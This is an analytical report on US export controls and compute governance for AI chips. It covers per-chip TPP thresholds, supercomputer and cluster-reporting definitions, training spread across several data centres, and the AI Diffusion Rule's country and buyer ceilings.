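Gaming chips at or above 4,800 are on the list, but exporters may be able to ship them under a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. For China, the 2023 version required the exporter to have a written purchase order and notify the Bureau, which then had 25 days to review the sale. The exception also covered data-centre chips in the entry's lower tier, paragraph b, which the Bureau said "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use to train large systems. One notification could cover several shipments under the same purchase order. Officials could object to a sale, but the exception set no limit on the number of chips.

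### CloudMatrix 384: weaker chips in a stronger system

The CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025 by the Chinese electronics company Huawei, is the clearest example of what good links can do for weaker chips. Its optical links connect 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors across 16 racks so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. Nvidia's comparable product at the time, the GB200 NVL72, put 72 chips in one rack. The performance figures below are theoretical peaks for 16-bit arithmetic, and the power figures are analysts' estimates.

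| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Performance, petaflops | 300 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 1,229 | 576 |
| Power, kilowatts | 559 | 145 |
| Petaflops per 100 kilowatts | 54 | 124 |

Each Huawei chip has less than a third of the arithmetic performance of an Nvidia chip. By using more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's system, Huawei built a system with about 1.7 times the total performance and twice the memory bandwidth. It also needs almost four times the power, or about 2.3 times as much for the same arithmetic.

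At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a CloudMatrix uses roughly $220,000 more electricity a year than Nvidia's racks would for the same amount of arithmetic. Press reports put its price at about $8 million. A buyer who cannot get Nvidia's racks but has enough electricity can tolerate that extra expense.

CloudMatrix is weaker evidence about chips below the American thresholds, because its Ascend 910C chips each have a TPP of about 12,000, around three quarters of the H100's and well over the 4,800 threshold. A buyer who wanted 300 petaflops from H20s would need about 2,000 of them. At 400 watts each, they would draw about 810 kilowatts, not counting networking and cooling. The H20's fast links would help inside each server, but connecting 250 servers as tightly as those in CloudMatrix would be a large engineering project.

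Huawei's total also depends on how many processors and memory stacks it can obtain, which newer parts of the entry address. Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of package area. A stack that carries 800 gigabytes per second from a package of 110 square millimetres has about 7.3. The paragraph applies to memory shipped separately, but not to stacks already packaged with a processor if processing is the package's main function, so it did not cover the memory in the H20.

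The other provision is for contract chip factories and packaging companies. In 2024 analysts found dies made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in Huawei's Ascend processors, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. Under requirements the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in 2025, these companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a listed data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption with an approved designer's attestation of the chip's TPP and density, or by showing that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The count includes every die in the package. This matters for a processor like the 910C, which combines two dies, because a factory that checked only one would miss half the chip.

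### Easy to check, but with no running total

The main advantage of a per-chip entry is that an exporter can apply it before shipping, using only a datasheet and a die measurement. Nobody has to inspect a data centre or predict what a customer will buy next year. After companies complained that the 2022 metric was ambiguous, the Bureau considered publishing a calculation guide but simplified the formula instead.

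The entry for computers, 4A090, is just as easy to apply. It covers any general-purpose computer with at least one listed chip, but not a computer full of H20s, because the H20 is not a listed chip. A commenter asked for an exemption for computers with only one listed chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security refused, because exporters could then avoid the control by building chips into larger products.

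Sales figures indicate how much computing power can pass a single-chip test. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter ending 27 April 2025, although the licence requirement came on 9 April. At an assumed price of $12,000 per chip, that is about 380,000 chips, or 57,000 H100-equivalents, in just over ten weeks.

Each revision also came after many of the chips had been sold. The A800 and H800 were available for up to a year before the 2023 rule, and the H20 for more than a year before the letter. A later licence requirement stops new shipments but does not shrink the clusters that customers have already built. This matters more for pooling than for most export problems, because old chips continue to add to total computing power.

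In 2023 the Bureau asked for comments on a design that would have limited pooling more directly. A manufacturer could sell a set of, for example, up to 256 AI chips that communicate freely with one another, with communication outside the set capped at 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. The chips would identify one another with cryptographic signatures, and tamperproof hardware would protect the keys. Products with such a lock could be exempt from the entry. The entry's 2025 text contains no such exemption.

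The lock would have been far stricter than the 2022 link limit. If a developer trained a model with 100 billion parameters on several sets of 256 H100s, each set would process a million tokens in about 6 seconds at 40 per cent of peak speed. Sending the results, at 2 bytes per parameter, would then take 200 seconds, because the set would have to move 200 gigabytes at the permitted rate. The chips would be idle about 97 per cent of the time, unless the developer found a way to train while exchanging results only once every few hundred rounds.

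## Defining a cluster, and training spread over several sites

The entries for AI chips limit properties that make pooling easier, but they don't describe the pooled system, which American officials have tried to define separately. In October 2022 they added a definition of a supercomputer to the export regulations and required a licence for parts that a supplier knows will go into one in China. A year later the White House set a reporting threshold for large AI clusters owned by American companies. Measured in Nvidia H100s, that threshold is at least 30 times as high as the one in the supercomputer definition, and the exact ratio depends on the number format.

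Both definitions describe machines located close together. Large developers now train models across several data centres, and a company that only runs a finished model for users does not need a single large cluster.

### The supercomputer definition of October 2022

The rule that created the chip entry also expanded controls on supercomputers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). It defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a combined theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or at least 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second. This definition was still in the regulations in August 2026. The 64-bit threshold is below the peaks of China's two fastest machines on the Top500 list when the rule was issued, Tianhe-2A (about 101 petaflops) and Sunway TaihuLight (about 125).

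The volume is based on the size of a rack. A rack 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high takes up 104 cubic feet, so 400 of them side by side fill the space and cover 6,400 square feet of floor. The space may also include empty floor between the racks and neighbouring storeys of the same building.

This definition counts machines that a buyer connected with an ordinary network, which older computer controls left out. A note describes a typical supercomputer as thousands of closely coupled cores connected in parallel by networking technology, with shared memory, separate memories or both. Officials based the definition on how much space the machines take up rather than what kind of cable joins them, presumably because machines in one hall are easy to wire together.

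Physical closeness is an imperfect sign that machines work together, because a hall of servers that hundreds of unrelated customers rent by the hour can be as dense as a training cluster. The regulations define a "system" as a combination of items that operate together to perform a function. They don't explain how this definition applies to a hall whose machines could work on one task but usually don't.

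### The licence requirement and what a supplier must know

Suppliers deliver a supercomputer in parts, so an export list entry for the finished machine would rarely apply to a shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security instead attached its definition of a supercomputer to an end-use control, in *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*.

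A supplier needs a licence if three conditions hold. First, the item must fall under one of the ECCNs named in the control. These include 3A991 and 4A994, which cover many chips and computers too weak for the AI entries, such as Nvidia's H20. They also include the ECCNs for products with encryption, which cover much ordinary server and network equipment. Second, the item must be for a supercomputer in Macau or a D:5 country, or for a component of one. This covers building, installing, operating, maintaining and repairing the machine, so replacement parts need a licence too. Third, the supplier must have "knowledge" of that use at the time of shipment.

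Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Officials can infer that awareness if a supplier consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A supplier with an order for 600 eight-chip H20 servers for one building in Shanghai would know enough to apply the test. Each H20 performs about 44 trillion operations per second at 32 bits, so the 4,800 chips would reach about 211 petaflops. A supplier of 50 servers for the same building can apply the test only if it learns what else will be installed there.

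No licence exception waives the requirement. Officials generally presume denial, but they presume approval for users headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a company from Macau or a D:5 country owns a majority stake in them.

The Bureau can also require a licence regardless of what the supplier knows, by notifying it that there is an unacceptable risk the item will end up in a supercomputer. The government gave Nvidia much the same reason when it restricted the H20 in April 2025.

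This control comes closer to limiting total computing power than any chip entry does, because it covers even weak chips based on the system they will join. Its weakness is that one supplier has to judge the system's total computing power when several suppliers may each supply part of it.

### The reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence (Federal Register, 2023). The order directed the Commerce Department to make companies report any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, including its location and total computing power, but did not restrict sales.

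Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster was reportable if it met three conditions:

- its machines stood together in a single data centre
- data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them "transitively"
- its theoretical maximum for training AI was 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second.

"Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same set even without a direct link. A cluster therefore ends at the last machine that the fast network reaches, whereas the supercomputer definition leaves the boundary open.

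The order also required reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster just large enough to be reportable could perform that many in about a month, taking 29 days at 40 per cent of its theoretical peak, or about 12 days at full peak.

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version in September 2024, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposal kept the figure of 10²⁰ but raised the network speed limit to 300 gigabits per second. Typical H100 clusters, with 400 gigabits per second for each chip, exceed both the earlier limit and the new one, while many clusters of the older A100, with 200 gigabits per second, exceed only the earlier limit.

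The Bureau also dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. On a plain reading, two buildings with a fast enough network between them could then count as one cluster, although the Bureau kept the phrase "data center networking" and didn't explain how to measure a link between sites.

Companies would have reported every quarter on what they already had and what they planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. After its last reportable activity, a company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that their reporting would take a total of about 5,000 hours a year.

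The proposal never became a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as proposed but not enacted. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. A new order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review all actions agencies had taken under the old one.

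Other drafts used similar definitions. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, reused the thresholds of 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 gigabits per second and would have required cluster operators to check certain customers. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, drafted a treaty that would require countries to monitor any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a far lower limit.

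### What each threshold means in H100s

The number of chips needed to reach each threshold depends on how many bits the calculation uses for each number. An H100 can perform about 67 trillion operations per second at 64 bits with its matrix units, and about half that without them. It can perform 67 trillion at 32 bits, 989 trillion at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits.

| Threshold | Number format | H100s |
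|---|---|---|
| Treaty proposal of 2025 | Not applicable | 16 |
| November 2026 rule, 12 million TPP | The chip's highest-scoring format | 760 |
| Supercomputer, 100 petaflops | 64-bit | 1,500 |
| Supercomputer, 200 petaflops | 32-bit | 3,000 |
| Executive order, 10²⁰ per second | 8-bit | 50,500 |
| Executive order, 10²⁰ per second | 16-bit | 101,000 |
| Executive order, 10²⁰ per second | 32-bit | 1.5 million |

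A system counts as a supercomputer if it reaches either figure, so about 1,500 H100s are enough. At 32 chips per rack, they fill 47 racks, which take up about an eighth of the permitted space.

The executive order did not specify a number format. The words "for training AI" rule out 64-bit arithmetic in practice, but developers were training in 16-bit formats when the order appeared and have since moved part of the work to 8 bits. Counting operations at 8 bits instead of 16 halves the number of chips needed to reach the threshold. When xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, the cluster had a peak of 1.98 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 8 bits, almost twice the threshold, and 0.99 × 10²⁰ at 16 bits, 1 per cent below it.

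The Bureau's 2024 proposal cleared up two smaller ambiguities but still didn't specify a number format. It counted a multiply-accumulate as two operations, and it excluded the speed-up that chips get from skipping zeros. Including that speed-up would have lowered the 8-bit figure to about 25,000 H100s.

Numerical precision matters more with newer chips. Nvidia's GB200 rack, with 72 chips, performs 180 petaflops at 16 bits, 360 at 8 bits and 720 at 4 bits, so 10²⁰ operations per second could mean 40,000, 20,000 or 10,000 chips. Nvidia's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly in a 4-bit format in 2025, so the 10,000-chip figure is no longer purely theoretical.

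The supercomputer definition specifies number formats, but they are the wrong ones for AI. About 100,000 H20s would be needed to meet the definition at 64 bits, because Nvidia gave that chip almost no 64-bit capability, but only about 4,550 at 32 bits. Those 4,550 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 10.8 million, the same as 680 H100s, yet a cluster of H100s becomes a supercomputer only at 1,500 chips. If TPP is used to measure value for AI, the definition is more than twice as strict for the H20, the weaker chip.

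Total processing performance (TPP) avoids most of these difficulties, since an H100 has the same score at 8 bits and at 16. Even a threshold in H100-equivalents needs such a convention to apply to other chips. The treaty proposal's 16 H100s equal about 107 H20s by TPP, but only 24 by 32-bit speed.

### Why training needs fast links

All these thresholds except those in the November 2026 rule and the Bureau's 2024 proposal rest on the assumption that a powerful system's chips are at or near a single site, because chips training the same model have to keep exchanging results.

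Developers divide the work in several ways. In tensor parallelism, several chips share a single large multiplication and exchange partial results many times for each piece of text, which usually requires the very fast links inside a server or rack. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers of the model and pass intermediate results along. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a whole copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text. The groups then average their gradients, the corrections to every parameter calculated from the batch, before starting the next batch.

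Data parallelism suits long distances best, because the groups communicate only once per batch. But each exchange contains a number for every parameter. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, considers training over home internet connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. It calculates that one exchange would take about 8 days for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The training run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would last some 5,000 years.

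The researcher Ege Erdil said in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible for this reason, though training across several small data centres might work.

### Large runs over several data centres

Companies can buy much better connections than home users can. They lay or lease optical fibre between their own sites and reserve it for training. They spread training over several sites mainly to get enough electricity, since a utility that can supply 500 megawatts in each of ten places may be unable to supply 5 gigawatts in one.

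Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were each trained in more than one data centre. The companies have not published the distances between the sites. Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*.

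That analysis also models a much larger run, spread over 23 data centres near American gas power plants with spare capacity and connected by a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. Together the data centres draw 10 gigawatts and contain about 3.7 million chips. In 100 days they would perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations, about 100 times as many as xAI used for Grok 4, the largest run known when the analysis appeared.

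The sites must be able to exchange gradients quickly enough. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. That makes about 1.8 million batches, with 4.8 seconds allowed for each. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. At two bytes per parameter, sending the gradients over links of 6 petabits per second adds about 190 milliseconds. The whole exchange therefore takes about 220 milliseconds, less than 5 per cent of the time allowed for a batch. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would finish at most five days late.

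Links of 6 petabits per second have 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI puts the cost of the network at about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the roughly $90 billion the data centres would cost without their chips.

The result depends heavily on batch size. The analysis assumes, by extrapolating from smaller experiments, that developers can use batches about 17 times as large as the largest in V3's training. With batches of V3's size, each would take only 0.27 seconds to process, and a 0.22-second exchange would almost double the length of the run. Large batches also matter within a single site. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data will begin to limit training at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, unless developers increase batch sizes aggressively.

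The 5 per cent figure is also modelled rather than measured, and it leaves out some practical difficulties. More links mean more failures, and engineers have to coordinate more equipment. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus as long as they can get the power.

Runs like this weaken the single-site condition in the 2023 order more than they weaken the threshold. The smallest of the 23 sites would have about 1,530 racks of 72 chips each, with a peak of 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits, so every site would be reportable by itself. But a government that read 23 separate reports would not learn from them that the sites formed one system, or how large that system was.

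### Exchanging results less often

A second approach reduces the traffic instead of speeding up the links. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works in two loops:

1. Each site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on its own data for up to 500 steps, without contacting the others.
2. Each site then compares its parameters with those it started from.
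3. The sites average these differences and use the average to update the shared model.
4. Every site takes the updated model and begins again.

Sites that train for 500 steps between exchanges need about a five-hundredth of the bandwidth. They can reduce this further by rounding each number in the exchange to 8 or 4 bits, by sending only the largest changes, or by sending one part of the model while they continue to train the rest. In the example with home connections, exchanging every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years of communication to 10, and sending 4-bit instead of 32-bit numbers would cut that to a little over one. A home computer would still lack the memory to hold such a model.

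DiLoCo saves communication at the expense of learning. While the sites work separately their copies drift apart, and an average of several drifting copies is not as good as one model that learned from all the data in order. The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI calculates from later experiments that going from one site to eight costs as much performance as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, then

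extra computation for n sites = 1.5^(log n / log 8).

Training across two sites would need about 15 per cent more computation than training at one, 64 sites would need 2.25 times as much as one, and 10,000 sites about 6 times as much. The last figure is only a rough guide because it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. For a handful of large sites, the increase is small enough for a well-funded developer to accept.

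In 2025 researchers used a related method, DiLoCoX, to train a model with 107 billion parameters on 20 servers with eight A800s each. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, reports a loss of 4.20, against 3.90 with ordinary synchronisation and 5.23 with an older compression method. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and the 0.30 gap between DiLoCoX and ordinary synchronisation is large for a language model. The researchers did not disclose how much text they used and published no detailed evaluations, so the experiment shows that the method runs at this size but not that it produces a good model.

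### Training over the internet

Start-ups such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research use these methods to train models on computers that belong to many different people. Kryś and colleagues call this decentralised training because the goal is for no single party to coordinate the work, though no project has yet removed central coordination entirely. They use "distributed training" only for one company training across several sites.

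Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, from 2024, has 10 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 1 trillion tokens, using servers on several continents. The servers worked independently for about 38 minutes between synchronisations, which lasted 7 minutes, so they were communicating for about 16 per cent of the time. The whole run took about 6 × 10²² operations.

Kryś and colleagues note that models trained across several sites do worse on benchmarks than others of similar size. Epoch AI compares INTELLECT-1 with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which took a similar amount of computation to train, and finds that they perform about equally well. Both findings would make sense if INTELLECT-1 was held back mainly by too little training for its size, and less by slow connections between sites.

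The more serious limit is the amount of computing power. By the end of 2025, the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of what the largest company runs used. The most powerful active network that Epoch AI found, Templar, delivered about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, about 1/300 of what a frontier data centre delivers.

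These networks are growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both rates held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will hold and uses two earlier projects to estimate a ceiling. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to the training of GPT-4. Equipment worth as much as the Bitcoin network, about $30 billion, could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for a frontier model in 2025. Neither comparison is close, because Folding@home relied on volunteers rather than investors and Bitcoin miners earn money directly from their machines. The conclusion that internet projects won't reach the frontier this decade depends on how much hardware people will contribute, not on a technical barrier.

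### What remains of the single cluster

Researchers disagree about how much distributed training matters for policy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI hardware, calls the assumption that frontier training happens in identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile". It warns that if distributed training continues to scale, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically. It also takes seriously a critic, Mueller, who argues that AI computation is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over computing infrastructure in general.

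Kryś and colleagues draw the milder conclusion that low-communication methods change where developers can use chips but do not reduce the number they need, so export controls on chips keep their value. Large companies can adopt any useful method that decentralised projects invent, and they still have far more hardware. Kryś and colleagues suggest that controls might also focus on memory speed and on the links inside a server. American officials had moved in that direction with the H20 a few months earlier.

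The evidence favours the milder view for now. The large training runs over several sites took place in data centres that draw hundreds of megawatts and are hard to overlook, and the runs that would be hard to detect are about a thousand times smaller. The condition that a cluster stand in one building is no longer justified. The Bureau dropped it from its 2024 proposal, and the November 2026 rule has a separate provision for linked data centres.

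### Serving a model

Most use of AI is inference, in which a trained model answers requests. Inference needs much less coordination than training, because each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and can answer a request without contacting any other group. To serve more users, a company adds copies.

The size of the smallest useful group of chips depends mainly on memory. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 100 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so two can hold the model, with some room left for the text of current conversations. DeepSeek's V3 needs about 670 gigabytes, which is slightly too much for a server with eight H100s (640 gigabytes) but fits on one with eight H20s (768 gigabytes).

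Speed also depends on how fast the chips can read memory. To produce each token, they must read every parameter used in the calculation. Two H100s can read 100 gigabytes in about 15 milliseconds, which gives a single user at most 67 tokens per second. The same read can serve dozens of users at once, which is how providers make inference affordable.

Large groups are still more efficient. DeepSeek reported that the units it used for writing V3's answers had 320 chips each, so that every chip could handle a small part of the model for many users. Such a unit is still far smaller than any cluster the executive order would have made reportable. A company can add capacity beyond that size with more units, which need no fast links between them. A company with 635 eight-chip H20 servers has about 12 million TPP, and it can answer roughly the same number of requests whether the servers are in one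 hall or in twenty cities.

A definition based on one connected system is therefore a poor guide to how many people a company can serve or how many AI agents it can run at once. The company's total computing power across all its sites is a better guide, and most computing power is outside the biggest clusters. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the largest data centres held about 300,000 H100-equivalents each, less than 2 per cent of the world's 15.7 million.

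Kryś and colleagues point out that running even a freely available model for large numbers of users takes specialised chips that most people cannot afford, usually in data centres. Governments can regulate this hardware, although developers are also working on ways to run models over networks without a central operator.

Operations per second alone are a poor measure of a cluster's total computing power. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI published an index in November 2026 that compares inference hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by operations per second.

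Part of training has also come to resemble inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Generating the attempts takes most of the chip time, and separate machines can do it with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. In 2025 Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributing machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much computing power as those that updated the model. Later tests suggested that INTELLECT-2 was somewhat worse than the model it was trained from, but Kryś and colleagues found it unclear whether the decentralised method was the cause.

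## Ceilings on how much a buyer or country may receive

Officials can also limit total computing power by capping how much each buyer receives, wherever the buyer installs it. The most complete design of this kind was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in January 2025 but never enforced. It set ceilings in total processing performance (TPP) for individual buyers, data-centre operators and countries. Since January 2026, a different ceiling, tied to American sales, has applied to licences for China.

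### Yearly flow and installed stock

A ceiling can apply to flow, which is what a buyer receives in a given period, or to stock, which is what the buyer holds at a given moment. The two are related:

stock at the end of a year = stock at the start + chips received − chips retired, sold or moved away

Under a yearly limit F on new chips, a buyer's stock can grow until old chips leave service as fast as new ones arrive. If every chip lasts L years, the stock levels off at F × L. The Diffusion Rule's smallest allowance was 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. A buyer who used all of it and kept each chip for five years would end up with 134.5 million TPP, or about 8,500 H100s.

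A limit on the stock of chips a buyer holds is closer to the purpose of the controls than a limit on the flow of deliveries, because a developer trains a model on the chips it has running, regardless of when they arrived. Flow is easier to check because every delivery leaves an invoice and a shipping record. To measure a stock, officials also need to know how many chips the buyer had before they started counting and how many have since broken or left its possession.

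### The ceilings in the Diffusion Rule

The rule required a licence to send the most powerful listed chips, those in 3A090.a, to any country, but eased that requirement for some destinations. Companies based in the United States or 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could receive chips in those countries without a ceiling once they signed a certificate promising, among other things, not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a closed model using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, sellers had to report such a buyer only when its cumulative total reached 253 million TPP, equivalent to about 16,000 H100s.

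Officials continued to presume denial of export license applications for China, the other D:5 countries and Macau. The ceilings applied to the remaining countries, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

| Who the ceiling applied to | TPP | H100s | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | Each calendar year |
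| All licensed buyers in one country | 790 million | 50,000 | 2025 to 2027 |
| One approved "national" operator in one country | 633 million, rising to 5,064 million | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Steps from early 2025 to 2027 |
| One approved "universal" operator | Shares of the company's own total | No fixed number | No end date |

Chips did not count towards a country's ceiling if a private company held them only to develop or make products, or to store the chips in a warehouse. The company had to keep records of how many chips entered and left each facility.

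### One order through the accounts

Suppose a cloud company in Warsaw with no special approval orders 1,000 H100s from an American seller. The order totals 15.8 million TPP, which is under the yearly allowance, so the seller can use a licence exception for small quantities.

First, the Warsaw company certifies that it has not received 26.9 million TPP under the exception that year from all suppliers combined, and that this order will not take it over the limit. Because the shipment exceeds 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s), the seller must also notify BIS. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, this notice must come before the export. The seller then ships the chips and has 30 days to send BIS the buyer's certificate. The company has 11.1 million TPP, or about 700 H100s, left in its allowance for the year. The order does not reduce Poland's allocation, because BIS counted only licensed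 chips against a country. If the company later used up its allowance, it would have to tell BIS itself.

This procedure addresses a weakness of the supercomputer control, under which a supplier may not know what other suppliers are delivering. The buyer knows, so the buyer has to certify the total, and BIS can check the total by adding up the certificates.

In September the company orders another 1,000 H100s, which would take it over the yearly limit. The seller therefore applies for a licence, stating the order's aggregate TPP and attaching a purchase order. The purchase order had to be for an actual sale and licences generally lasted one year, which made it harder to reserve part of a country's allocation without using it. BIS would presume approval as long as Poland had enough of its allocation left. The licence would use 15.8 million TPP, or 2 per cent, of Poland's 790 million. Once a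 country had used up its allocation, BIS would deny further applications.

The following year the company wins approval as a national operator. In a similar example in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a newly approved company no longer needs licences and has its own allocation, which does not count against the country's. BIS did not explain whether chips the company had already received under licence would also stop counting against the country's allocation.

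### Approved data-centre operators

The approvals grew out of the validated end-user programme, under which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) vets a foreign customer once and exporters can then ship to it without a licence for each shipment. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres in October 2024. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to describe their customers, security and compliance procedures, and that the host government had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe.

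Three months later, the Diffusion Rule split the programme in two. Companies from almost anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries could apply for national status, which came with a separate allocation for each country where they operated. The owner of the chips had to apply, and if another company ran them, both companies needed approval.

BIS set the national allocations about 12 months behind its estimate of the cluster size that the most advanced models would need. An operator could have held the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in a country at the end of 2025, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. A 12-month lag implies that BIS expected the leading clusters to reach about 270,000 H100s by the end of 2025, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 300,000 H100-equivalents for the largest data centres at that time.

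Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could get universal status, which let them build data centres in most of the world under one approval. How much they could place abroad was limited to a share of all the AI computing power they owned, counting parents and subsidiaries. No more than 25 per cent could be outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. With 1 million H100s, it could place up to 500,000 abroad, including at most 250,000 outside the allied group and at most 70,000 in any one country outside it, such as India.

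The 790 million TPP allocation therefore did not limit a country's total computing power. Several national operators could each have their own allocation in the same country. Five of them could together have held 1.6 million H100s there by 2027, in addition to the 50,000 for licensed buyers and whatever universal operators and small buyers had installed. Buyers that BIS had vetted had a much higher ceiling than those it had not, and BIS wrote that one purpose of the country allocations was to encourage companies to meet the security conditions for approval.

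### What the country allocation counted

BIS described the country allocation as a limit on the "installed base", a stock, that covered the whole period to the end of 2027. Chips that a country lost through damage, failure, relocation or resale would no longer count. But the count began in January 2025 and left out chips already in the country, so the allocation would in effect have limited net additions since that date.

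Elsewhere in the same document, BIS wrote that it would measure progress by adding up the TPP licensed to each destination "in a given calendar year", which suggests an annual limit. If the 790 million limit had reset every January, a country could have received 2.37 billion TPP by the end of 2027, or about 150,000 H100s instead of 50,000. A single limit for the whole period is more likely, because BIS called the figure cumulative and planned a public dashboard of the TPP licensed to date.

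Even on that reading, BIS's data would have tracked the flow of chips. A licence permits a seller to ship chips, but it doesn't show that they arrived or still work. To work out the installed base from licences, BIS would also have needed reports of chips that were never delivered, had broken or had been moved elsewhere. Owners would have had a reason to report every loss, because each one would have made room under the ceiling for a new purchase.

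### From publication to rescission

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. BIS dropped it about 48 hours before that deadline and called its requirements "burdensome", according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, promised a strategy to share American AI technology with trusted countries and keep it from adversaries.

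The legal text stayed in place for another 18 months. After Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for a ruling, GAO found that the May announcement had only begun to rescind the rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO also treated the instruction not to enforce the rule as a rule itself under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. BIS sent a formal rescission to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

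The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in its rule on remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The new rule states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept two parts, the exception for manufacturing and storage and the worldwide application to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Neither part sets a ceiling. The data-centre approval programme of October 2024 came from an earlier rule, so it presumably continues without the allocations.

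Since BIS never applied the ceilings, no evidence exists of how well the certificates and deductions would have worked.

### China: a ceiling tied to American sales

Chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth are eligible for case-by-case review under the January 2026 policy. The Federal Register (2026) gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, at 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X is just under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second.

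The 50 per cent cap applies to each product separately:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to customers for use in the United States

The applicant counts the units American customers received between the product's first commercial shipment in the United States and the date of the application. If they had received 600,000 H200s by then, up to 300,000 could go to China. That is six times what the Diffusion Rule would have allocated in total to licensed buyers in a country such as Poland.

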